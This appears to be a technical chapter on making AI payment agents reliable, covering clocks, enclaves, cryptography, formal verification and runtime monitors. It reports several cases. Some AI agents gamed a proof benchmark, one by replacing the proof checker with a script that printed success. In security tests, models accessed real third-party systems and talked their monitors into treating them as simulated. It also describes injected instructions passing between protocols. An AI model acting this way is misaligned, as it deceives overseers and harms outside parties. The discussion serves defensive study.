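Protocols use clocks to decide how long to wait for messages. With a known limit on message delay, three payment agents can withstand one Byzantine fault, but only if each agent measures that limit correctly. An agent whose clock runs fast may stop waiting before a conflicting message arrives and wrongly conclude that there was none.

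Google's Spanner database allows for clock error by treating the current time as a range and waiting until the range has passed. This works only if the true time lies within the range. Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2012) defended that assumption in *Spanner* with Google's machine statistics, in which bad processors were six times as likely as bad clocks.

Software can also mishandle a clock that is working as intended. At the start of 2017, an official leap second made time appear to run backwards on some of Cloudflare's servers. Cloudflare's software calculated a negative duration, which its programmers had assumed was impossible, and some programs crashed. At the peak, this affected about 0.2% of the DNS queries Cloudflare received.

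Networks can fail in ways that leave members with different information about which members are working. On 2 November 2020, a network switch at Cloudflare partly failed. In one group of three coordinating servers, the leader and one other server could each reach the third but not each other. The server cut off from the leader kept calling elections, so the group could not keep a stable leader. The incident disrupted Cloudflare's dashboard and API for six hours and 33 minutes.

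The servers followed their protocol throughout, and the network fault stopped progress but did not cause them to make conflicting decisions. A member can tell that replies have stopped but not why. Separate network routes reduce this risk if they do not share a switch.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave is a protected area in which a processor runs a program and keeps its data encrypted in memory. It is meant to stop the machine's operating system, and anyone who controls it, from reading or changing the program. If a contractor hosts a payment agent in an enclave, someone who breaks into the contractor's system should not be able to copy the agent's signing key.

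Remote attestation lets the company check this from a distance:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into the enclave.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a private key held in the chip.
3. The company uses the chip maker's certificate to check that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The company compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.

A valid attestation shows that a key certified by the chip maker signed the software's fingerprint. If the chip works as designed and the key is still secret, the expected software started in an enclave. The attestation does not show whether the software has bugs or whether the data it reads is true. If the agent sends its requests to a language model elsewhere, the attestation does not cover that model.

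The company has to trust the chip maker to have designed the enclave correctly and to certify only genuine chips. It also has to trust whoever holds the machine. In 2025, three research projects, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, broke the protection of widely used enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 in one project and less than $1,000 in each of the others. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted attestation keys, which an attacker can use to produce a valid attestation for software that is not in an enclave.

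Intel and AMD responded that their protections were not designed to stop attackers with physical access. Relying on these protections may be reasonable if the machine is in a well-guarded data centre owned by a company with no interest in the payments. It is much less reasonable if a competitor runs its agent on its own machine, because attestation is then supposed to constrain an operator who can open the case.

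### A smaller part to trust

Enclaves also contain a lot of software that has to be correct. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) puts the trusted base of one Intel design at 19 megabytes, including an entire Linux kernel. It instead moves the trusted part into a small component on the network card and treats the rest of the machine, including the processor and operating system, as possibly Byzantine.

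The card gives each outgoing message a number higher than the last and a code calculated from the message, the number, the card's identity and a secret key. The receiving card recalculates the code and checks that the number is the next in sequence. A faulty agent can still send a false message, but it cannot send two conflicting messages under the same number.

This restriction makes it possible to convert a protocol for crash faults into one for Byzantine faults without adding members. To tolerate *f* faulty members, the group needs 2*f* + 1 members instead of 3*f* + 1, so three payment agents would be enough to tolerate one faulty agent. Giantsidi and colleagues formally verified the card's security protocols, and their test systems handled up to six times the work of versions based on processor enclaves.

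Protocols that rely on trusted cards still assume that the card's maker, supply chain and physical package are trustworthy, and that its cryptography holds. If any of these assumptions fails, the consequences are more serious with fewer agents. With three agents and a quorum of two, two quorums may share only one agent. An attacker who controlled that agent and extracted its card's key could approve two versions of an invoice, each with a different partner, and the company would pay twice. With four agents and a quorum of three, controlling one agent would not be enough.

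### When a hard problem becomes easier

Digital signatures rely on mathematical problems with no known fast solution. RSA, a widely used scheme, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Cryptographers can often prove that anyone able to forge a signature could also solve the underlying problem. They have not proved that the problem is hard, so they rely on the record of failed attempts to solve it.

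On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

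The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld the names of the affected schemes, their own methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries. Three days earlier, the US cybersecurity agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had confirmed that the discoveries affect some cryptography in current use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of signature schemes. That would include most signatures on the internet, but it was cautious advice rather than a technical account. Without the methods, outsiders cannot estimate how difficult a forgery would be.

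If a protocol's proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature, the proof remains correct after someone learns to forge one, but its guarantee no longer applies to the system. The payment company's four agents probably use the same signature scheme, so an attacker who could forge one agent's signature from its public key could forge the others in the same way. The payment program would accept the forgeries as valid, and raising the quorum or adding suppliers would not help. The company could still detect the forgeries if each agent kept a separate record of what it had signed and another program checked each payment against those records before releasing it.

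The remedy is to replace the affected schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to do this in their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new US national security systems must use quantum-resistant schemes from 1 January 2027. Otto also notes that systems bought today may depend on the same cryptography for years. Equipment that cannot accept updates, such as a chip with a fixed signature scheme, may need replacing.

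The new schemes also rest on uncertain assumptions. In November, Anthropic shared an attack on lattice problems, the mathematical basis of two of the NIST standards. The joint statement describes these results as unrelated to the December weaknesses. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs a large quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the smallest versions of the standards, so it is only of theoretical interest for now. But the cryptographers in the group expect improvements. They recommend continuing the move to the new standards, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly.

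The payment program could follow this advice by requiring two signatures from each agent, made with unrelated schemes. If each scheme independently had a 5% chance of being broken during the system's life, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. The real chance is probably higher, because the same AI models can search for weaknesses in both.

AI can also expose a weak scheme before people depend on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, thought AI could hardly have become good at such attacks at a better time, because the world is just now choosing its new schemes. That is a good reason to test the new schemes with AI, but it is less reassuring for anyone who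 still depends on the old ones.

### False beliefs about the environment

An agent may also rely on its instructions for facts about its surroundings, for example that a bank account is a dummy or that the agent has no internet connection. The verifier in the KelpDAO theft received false information about events because an attacker had altered its data servers. A configuration mistake can also give an agent false information, without any attacker.

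Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in tests of its Claude models' hacking skills. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to third parties. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

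Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

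The models' errors contributed to the incidents, along with the misconfiguration. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had dismissed or misread considerable evidence that the internet was real. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested them. They missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

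Before each test, a short program could have tried to reach a public website from the test machine and cancelled the run if it succeeded. This check would have worked regardless of what anyone believed about the connection. When the payment company rehearses with fake invoices, it can similarly give its agents test keys that the live payment program does not accept. If someone connects the rehearsal to the live program by mistake, the agents' signatures cannot release any money.

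## What formal verification proves and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every order in which a protocol's messages can arrive. No set of tests can establish, for example, that a payment protocol never pays an invoice twice, because there are too many possible orders to test. Engineers can verify a design, the program that carries it out, or both.

### Checking a design

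To check a design, engineers write a model of it that lists everything that can change, the state the system starts in, and the steps it may take. For distributed systems, they most often use a language called TLA+. They then state an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the system can reach.

Suppose there are two versions of one invoice, X and Y, which name different bank accounts. Payment agents A, B and C are working, and D is faulty. At the start nobody has signed anything. The model allows three kinds of step:

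- A, B or C signs X or Y, if it has not yet signed either.
- D signs either version, whatever it has signed before.
- The payment program pays a version that has at least three signatures.

The invariant is that the program never pays both versions.

A model checker is a program that explores every state the model can reach, and this model has 140. Each working agent has signed nothing, X or Y, and D has signed nothing, X, Y or both, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 combinations of signatures. In 32 of these, one version has enough signatures and may or may not have been paid, which adds 32 states. None of the 140 states contains two payments. If the quorum were two, the checker would find a state with two payments and print the steps that led to it, in which A and D sign X, and B and D sign Y.

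The number of states grows quickly. If the agents handle five such invoices at once, there are 140⁵ states, or about 54 billion. Model checkers can skip states that are equivalent to ones they have already explored, but Donaldson explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) that such methods do not solve the problem in general. Engineers therefore check small versions of a design, relying on the observation that most design errors show up in a small example. This is often true, but it does not guarantee that the design works for larger groups.

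A proof can cover groups of every size. The usual method is induction: show that the invariant holds at the start, and that every possible step preserves it. "The program never pays both versions" does not work directly. Imagine a state in which the program has paid X, and Y has three signatures but is still unpaid. The invariant holds there, but the next step breaks it. The system can never reach this state, but the proof has to establish that, and it needs a stronger invariant to do so:

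*Each working agent has signed at most one version, and every paid version has at least three signatures.*

The invariant holds at the start, when there are no signatures or payments. Every step preserves it, because a working agent signs only if it has signed nothing before, D's signatures do not affect what the working agents have signed, and the program pays only with three signatures. If the program had paid both versions, the two quorums would share a working agent that had signed both, which the invariant rules out.

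Finding the stronger invariant is often the hard part. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from etcd, a widely used data store whose servers elect a leader in each numbered term. The proof that no term has two leaders needs the additional facts that every leader has votes from a quorum and that no server votes for two candidates in one term.

### From the design to the program

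A program can contain mistakes even when the design it implements is correct. To verify the program, engineers prove that everything it does corresponds to a step the design allows. Such proofs have taken a lot of work. According to figures Donaldson cites, the verified operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When the seL4 team added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

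Many teams verify only the design and write the program by hand. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) points out that TLA+ gives these teams no way to detect when the program no longer matches the specification.

### "It is verified, therefore it is safe"

This argument needs four premises:

- The specification captures what the users want.
- The model matches the real system.
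- The verification tools are sound.
- The environment behaves as assumed.

If all four are true, the system does what its users want. But any of them can be false even if the proof is correct.

Suppose the payment company has proved that it never pays two versions of the same invoice. If a contractor sends the same bill again under a new invoice number, the company pays twice. The theorem is still true, but the specification was too narrow to rule out the second payment. A proof cannot establish that a specification is complete, because completeness depends on what people want, and the proof covers only what the specification says.

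The model may also oversimplify the system. In the model above, a working agent checks that it has signed nothing and then signs, all in one step. A real agent might process two requests at once, find no earlier signature during either check, and sign two different versions, which cannot happen in the model.

Unsound tools could accept a false proof or turn a correct program into faulty machine instructions. The environment includes everything outside the proved code, such as the network, the hardware and the attacker. It also includes the fault threshold, because the proof assumes that only D is faulty.

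*Igloo* (Sprenger, Klenze and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for extending a proof about a design to programs in Java and Python, and lists the assumptions behind the guarantee. The model of the environment has to include everything the real environment can do, and the tools have to be sound. Someone also has to start each program with the right settings and copy the specification correctly from one tool to another. Further work could remove some of these assumptions, for example by connecting the proof to a verified operating system. Others, such as the attacker model, "cannot be eliminated through formal proofs".

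An attacker model lists what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. Whether a real attacker can do more is an empirical question. In the KelpDAO theft, for example, a model that covered only stolen keys would have left out the altered data servers.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how often these premises fail in three research systems whose developers had proved both the design and the code correct. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service on several machines, using the consensus protocols MultiPaxos and Raft respectively, which tolerate crash faults. Chapar is a replicated data store that should never show a user an effect before its cause.

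Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a testing tool duplicated and reordered messages and caused disk errors. They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer joining the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved state before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
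| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to execute each request only once |
| Protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

IronFleet's specification did not require that a repeated request have no further effect, a requirement the NSA also found missing from MCP. IronFleet's program did recognise and ignore repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines of the program, the verifier still accepted it. A payment program built on this altered version could pay an invoice twice even though the proof would still be valid.

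IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They replied that they knew the specification lacked the requirement, their definition of correct replication did not include it, and an application could remove duplicates itself. They then added a comment to the source code explaining this. Their position is defensible, but someone who knew only that IronFleet was verified could easily have assumed that it included the protection. Fonseca and colleagues write that even they missed the gap at first.

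The bug in the build tool was more alarming because, when the prover crashed, the tool could report that any program was correct, even one that asserted something false. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. The prover supplied with IronFleet crashed because its files included incompatible libraries.

Most of the bugs in the joining layer came from wrong assumptions about the environment. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its messages over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate them. In Verdi, a server that was more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the leader when it tried to catch up. The code that failed came from verified code, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

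### Was the proof worth its cost?

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in verified systems and found none, but they found twelve in a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. This supports the case for verification, because consensus protocols are notoriously hard to program. However, nine of the eleven bugs in the verified systems' joining layer made servers crash or hang, which replication is supposed to protect against. The proofs protected the parts they covered, but users also depended on parts they did not cover.

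Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups' bug counts directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more features and users, and because the researchers searched them for bugs differently. The sample is still useful for judging what a protocol proof can achieve. Only twelve of its 555 bugs (2%) were protocol bugs, while 230 were in storage and 160 in management tools. A perfect protocol proof would have prevented few of them, although a protocol bug may do more damage than most.

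Derek Jones, who writes the Shape of Code blog, raised a different objection on a mailing list (Jones, 2017). He argued that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods, to find which method produces the most reliable software for a given budget. The study cannot answer this, because nobody gave an equally skilled team the same time to test an unverified version. Donaldson spent about twelve years on formal methods before moving mainly to fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of random inputs. Fuzzing found real bugs in programs with millions of lines, where proofs had been impractical, but it cannot show that no bugs remain.

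Proof and testing also work well together. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the specifications, the tools and the joining layer, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The parts containing the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. For the payment company, this suggests proving the small program that counts signatures and spending most of the testing budget on the code that connects it to the bank.

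### The unproved parts of a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source code requires. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) traces the bugs found in CompCert. None were in the verified parts, and most were in the unverified last stage, which expands some instructions and writes out the result as text.

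A proof can succeed even when its description of the machine is wrong, as one group of bugs in CompCert shows. Some of the compiler's internal instructions overwrote the register that holds a function's return address, but their specification omitted this. The released compiler apparently still produced correct code, because it never relied on that register after it had been overwritten. If a programmer had added a common optimisation that did, the compiler would have produced wrong programs, and every proof would still have succeeded.

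Coq, the tool that checks CompCert's proofs, has averaged about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé consider this a smaller danger because someone would have to hit such a bug by accident, use it to prove something false, and not notice. They recommend testing the description of the processor against real hardware instead. They also observe that academic researchers pay much more attention to other trusted parts, in which nobody had found a bug.

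### Raft in practice

The Raft protocol has a written proof, a TLA+ specification and a machine-checked proof, but *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) finds that the Raft libraries in production use have no published machine-checked proofs. The etcd project added a partial TLA+ specification in 2024 and a tool that compares real runs with it. Most of the other projects rely on injecting faults and observing the results.

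In 2026, the testing company Antithesis reported bugs in every Raft implementation it had tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. In the tests, Lim and two co-workers ran three servers, sent them random commands, and checked whether all three had applied the same commands in the same order. Disrupting the network was enough to make the servers' command sequences differ.

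The most serious bug in HashiCorp Raft came from a shortcut in how it handles heartbeats, the messages a leader sends to show that it is still active. Raft's designers assumed that each server finishes handling one event before starting the next, but HashiCorp's program handles heartbeats separately from everything else, presumably so that a busy server does not start an unnecessary election.

Suppose server A was elected leader for term 7, but B has already won term 8. Before any message about this reaches A, A starts to record a client's command. Midway through, a heartbeat from B arrives and changes A's term number to 8. A then records the command as belonging to term 8, although B leads that term. B may record a different command at the same position with the same term number. Raft treats two entries with the same position and term as identical, so the servers do not detect the conflict.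 In one test, three servers agreed on 243 commands, and then one of them applied a different 244th.

The proof of Raft is unaffected, because the program did something the model does not allow. Another of the three bugs Antithesis found in HashiCorp Raft came from a missing step. When a server receives a saved copy of the system's state that conflicts with its own log, Raft's published instructions require it to discard the log. The program kept the log, so the server could reject every later update and request the saved state again, forever. Raft's TLA+ specification would not have helped, because it does not cover saved states.

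Antithesis sells the testing service that found these bugs, so it benefits if readers conclude that proofs are not enough. It also chose which implementations to test and which bugs to describe. However, it published its test program and a detailed explanation of each HashiCorp bug, so other engineers can check them. Lim calls formal verification a great starting point and expects that a consensus program written without a formal specification would contain far more bugs.

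### Agent protocols against eleven principles

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied model checking to five protocols that AI agents use: MCP, A2A, ANP for negotiation between agents, ACP-Cap for communication between agents, and ACP-Client for connecting coding agents to editors. They turned the rules in each specification into a TLA+ model and checked the model against eleven principles of their own.

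One principle is that an agent may pass on only permissions it already has. In the payment system, an agent that may only read invoices should not be able to give another agent permission to pay them. Other principles require that users explicitly consent to sensitive actions, that every action leaves a record, and that outside text cannot change an agent's controlling instructions.

Of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle, 33 contained a violation. Zheng and Zhang sort the properties they checked into four categories and distinguish requirements that a specification contains from ones it lacks, so a violation does not necessarily mean that developers broke a protocol's rules.

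| Category | What the specification contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated | A binding rule | MCP servers must sanitise the output of their tools |
| Recommended | Advice | MCP servers should make access tokens expire |
| Hardening | Nothing on this point | A2A sets no limit on the permissions an agent can pass on |
| Completeness | Little or nothing on a whole part of the protocol | ANP describes only vaguely how a session ends |

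Zheng and Zhang found that MCP's official software kit did not sanitise tool output at all. This is a broken requirement, and the kit's developers could fix it without changing the protocol. A2A's lack of a limit on delegation is a missing requirement. A program could follow A2A perfectly, with a machine-checked proof that it does, and still let an agent pass on permissions it never had. Only a change to the specification, or an extra rule in the system that uses A2A, would prevent that.

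The count of 33 also depends on the principles. Someone who thinks record-keeping is up to each company would not count its absence from a protocol as a fault. The models had only two or three agents and two permissions, so they can miss problems that arise only in larger groups. People also had to interpret specifications written in ordinary English. Zheng and Zhang therefore keep separate categories for violations that result from their own modelling or from ambiguous text, and they describe their findings as preliminary.

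The protocols have also changed since the study appeared in March 2026. One principle requires a system to revoke an agent's credentials when its session closes, but MCP removed sessions in July. The principle has to be restated before anyone can check the current version of MCP against it.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Suppose the payment company uses one protocol for approvals, which releases a payment only after a manager has clicked "allow". This is safe as long as requests can come only from the approval screen. The company uses a second protocol to pass tasks between agents. This one has no consent step and does not need one, because none of its tasks can move money.

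An engineer then connects the two with a bridge that converts tasks into payment requests. Any agent that can send a task can now cause a payment that no manager has approved. Both protocols still work as designed, but each had a guarantee of the form "if A, then P". The bridge made A false for both, because approval requests no longer come only from the screen and tasks can now move money.

Zheng and Zhang built five models of connected protocols, and the model checker found violations of 20 of the 21 invariants they checked. In one pattern, a tool returns text containing hidden instructions, and a bridge carries them into a protocol for delegating work, where they lead an agent to grant more permissions than it should. In another, a user's software connects to a tool server that forwards requests to a second server without telling the user. The user has agreed to trust only the first server,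 but text from the second still reaches the user's agent. All five invariants checked for this arrangement failed, and Zheng and Zhang describe it as the most widely deployed of the five arrangements they modeled.

They report that analysing the protocols separately would have revealed none of the 20 violations. But the protocols already had gaps of their own, and several of the combined models start from such a gap and follow its effects across the bridge, so the result does not quite show that safe protocols become unsafe when connected. The example of the bypassed approval comes closer to showing this. Researchers had earlier shown that cryptographic protocols can also be secure separately and insecure together, so the problem is not limited to AI agents.

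Checking every combination of protocols soon becomes impractical. Five protocols form ten pairs and twenty form 190, not counting groups of three or different kinds of bridge. A company that connects only two or three protocols can still check its own arrangement, but it would have to treat the bridge as part of the system, with its own permissions and records, because the protocols' specifications don't cover it.

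### When AI writes the proofs

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Cheng and colleagues asked AI agents to prove 70 properties of real systems in TLA+, giving them only the TLA+ model and the property. The best AI model they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31. Cheng and colleagues also used AI agents to prove properties of several other designs, including the five properties of the Byzantine consensus protocol Bosco, which had previously been proved only on paper.

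Results are better when people have already done part of the work. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the best AI agent solved over 80% of 849 proof tasks from verified projects. Cheng and colleagues point out that such tests often supply the intermediate facts, which are hard to find. Some of the progress does not depend on language models. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos, 2026) describes a conventional search program that found the last missing step in 86 of 103 unfinished proofs about distributed systems.

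AI can also design the protocol it verifies. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a library of known techniques, reusable program parts and a proof checker. In about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199, the agent designed and programmed a new consensus protocol and proved it safe. On workloads with many reads, the protocol's average response time was 33% shorter than the fastest existing protocol's. The system also found four previously unreported safety flaws by formalising older protocols.

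The proof covers the safety of the protocol's model, but not liveness or whether the running program follows the model. Burgelin and colleagues had seen why these limits matter in an earlier trial, in which an ordinary coding agent worked without their special tools. Several of the programs it wrote stopped serving requests although a majority of the servers were still running.

A person does not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof. Donaldson explains that a proof checker, which is ordinary software, rejects any proof with an invalid step, so a mistake by the AI can waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass. This holds only if the checker works and the AI cannot interfere with it. Cheng and colleagues caught agents cheating in three ways:

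- One added a false assumption, from which anything follows.
- One relied on an intermediate result whose proof it had left out.
- One replaced the proof checker with a short script that printed "All 214 obligations proved".

Cheng and colleagues now lock the specification, trace every result that a proof uses, and check the final proof on a clean machine. These precautions would have stopped all three attempts. They also make bugs in the checker matter more than they did for CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé could assume that CompCert's designers would not deliberately search for a flaw in Coq, but an AI agent that tries anything to make the checker report success might find one.

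### The specification becomes the weak point

A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem states what people needed. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can write specifications that match a plain-English description, using 581 problems from programming competitions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed all the tests for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51% to 58%, and often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program.

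A specification can be too weak or too strong. In one of the paper's examples, a program must find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any place where the number occurs is too weak, and a verifier would approve a program that returns the third occurrence. A specification that does not allow for the number being absent is too strong, and a verifier would reject a correct program. People usually notice when a specification is too strong because a proof fails, but when it is too weak, the proof succeeds without any warning.

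A second AI does not reliably catch these errors. When Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to judge the specifications, it missed 26% of the failures that their tests found. The tests included inputs that human competitors wrote to break each other's programs, and these exposed errors that the competitions' official tests had missed.

Competition problems come with a precise description, but for real systems an AI agent has to work out what the developers intended. *Specula* (2026) reports that agents often use the textbook properties of a well-known protocol, even where the developers deliberately departed from it. An agent writing a specification for the payment program might require it to pay each invoice exactly once, although the company pays some large invoices in instalments.

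A proof can also cover the specification but not the program. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking, the proofs cover the specification, and an AI then writes the code, which is not proved to follow it. Checks built into the program can catch a violation while it runs, but only in the parts of the code that run.

AI-written proofs should still reduce the total risk. Suppose that 60 of every 100 serious faults in a company's systems are errors in programs and 40 are errors in specifications. If AI-written proofs remove 95% of the program errors, 43 faults remain. That is less than half as many as before, but 40 of them (93%) are specification errors, which more proofs will not find. The benefit would be smaller if the company also let AI write the specifications and people stopped reviewing them.

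The best protection is to test the specification. Fonseca and colleagues did this by deliberately breaking a program and checking whether the verifier rejected it. The payment company could delete the check for duplicate requests and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require the check. The company can use this test on the program that counts signatures and releases money, but not on the agents' decisions about which invoices to sign, because it has no mathematical definition of a genuine invoice.

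## Which rules a monitor can enforce

A proof covers a program before it runs, but the payment company can also check its agents while they work. A monitor is a program that intercepts each action before it takes effect and stops any that would break a rule. The payment program is a simple monitor, since it refuses to release money without three signatures. Monitors suit AI agents because they check what a language model tries to do, so nobody has to predict it. But there are rules that no monitor can enforce, even one without bugs that no agent can bypass.

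### Schneider's theorem

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules are within reach of a monitor that watches one system and halts it just before a violation. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. An execution is the whole sequence of steps that a system takes in one run, which may go on forever. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor has only one execution to go on. The rule must therefore sort executions into good and bad one at a time, without comparing them.
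2. The monitor knows only the past. If the steps so far are bad, it cannot let them through in the hope that later steps will put things right, because the system might stop first. So if a beginning τ is bad, τ followed by any continuation must also be bad.
3. The monitor has to act at a definite moment. Every bad execution must therefore have a finite beginning that is already bad.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. A liveness property such as "the company eventually pays every approved invoice" fails the third condition. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can simply do nothing.

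A monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Suppose the company must pay each approved invoice within 30 days. This is a safety property, because any violation happens at the end of the thirtieth day. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing, and halting the agents before they pay would only make the violation certain.

Schneider points out that such a rule becomes enforceable if it counts steps instead of seconds. For example, the company could forbid more than 50 other payments while an approved invoice is waiting. The monitor would enforce this by blocking the fifty-first, but the company might then make no payments at all.

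### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than halt execution can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors called edit automata, which can suppress or insert actions. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions until the series is complete and valid, then release them all.

Suppose a rule requires every payment to have a matching entry in an audit log, and the agent writes the entry after making the payment. The payment violates the rule only until the agent writes the entry, so the rule fails Schneider's second condition. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the payment until the entry appears.

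This works for rules under which a valid endless run keeps returning to a valid state, while an invalid one eventually stops doing so. These rules include practically every safety property and some liveness properties, but not the rule that the company eventually pays every approved invoice. A new invoice may always arrive before the company has paid the last one, so every invoice is eventually paid but at least one is always outstanding. Ligatti and colleagues give the same counterexample for a program that opens and closes files or other resources.

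An edit automaton must also be able to hold back actions or carry them out itself. A monitor cannot hold back an email if the agent needs the reply to continue, and it cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. The payment program therefore cannot sign for a silent agent. Giving it the agents' keys would solve that problem but defeat the purpose of having four agents.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies these results to AI agents that use tools. One rule it considers requires that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation came. A monitor that has to decide before an irreversible payment cannot enforce the rule, because it can't recall the money if no confirmation comes, and blocking the payment would also stop runs that would have complied. Ray proves that such monitors can enforce only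 safety properties.

### Actions a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for a few minutes after a failure, because it can block the login even though it could not prevent the failure. It cannot enforce a delivery deadline, because it cannot stop the clock from ticking past the deadline.

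Basin and colleagues also give necessary and sufficient conditions for a monitor to be able to enforce a rule. Roughly, every violation must happen through an action the monitor can block, a computer must always be able to decide whether the run so far is acceptable, and the rule must allow a system that has done nothing yet.

This distinction matters most for agents that belong to someone else. Suppose the company's suppliers run their agents on their own machines. The company can record the signatures that arrive, but it cannot stop a supplier's agent from signing two versions of an invoice. It also may not be able to observe the agent passing order data to a competitor, because A2A hides an agent's tools and memory.

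The company can sometimes move a rule to an action it controls. It can't prevent a second signature, but it can stop its payment program from counting it. Leaked data has no such remedy, so the last action the company can block is sending the data to the supplier. After that, it has to rely on contracts or platform terms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a link to an agent on the open web may have no governance.

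### Rules about more than one run

Suppose one of the company's agents negotiates prices and knows the budget. It offers a contractor $9,000 for a job when the budget is $50,000, and $7,000 for the same job when the budget is $20,000. Neither message mentions the budget and both offers are reasonable, but a contractor who knows how the agent behaves can learn something about the budget from the offer. Someone can detect the leak only by comparing the two runs.

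*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term hyperproperty for a requirement on a system's whole set of executions. The standard example is noninterference, which requires that secrets have no effect on what outsiders observe. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others.

Removing some of a system's possible executions never breaks a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the first two options are removed, every remaining output reveals the secret. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) notes that halting a system can also leak information,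 because an attacker may learn something from seeing it stop.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents and proves that a monitor which checks runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no leaks of this kind. A single run always complies by itself because there is no other run for it to differ from, so any alarm would be false.

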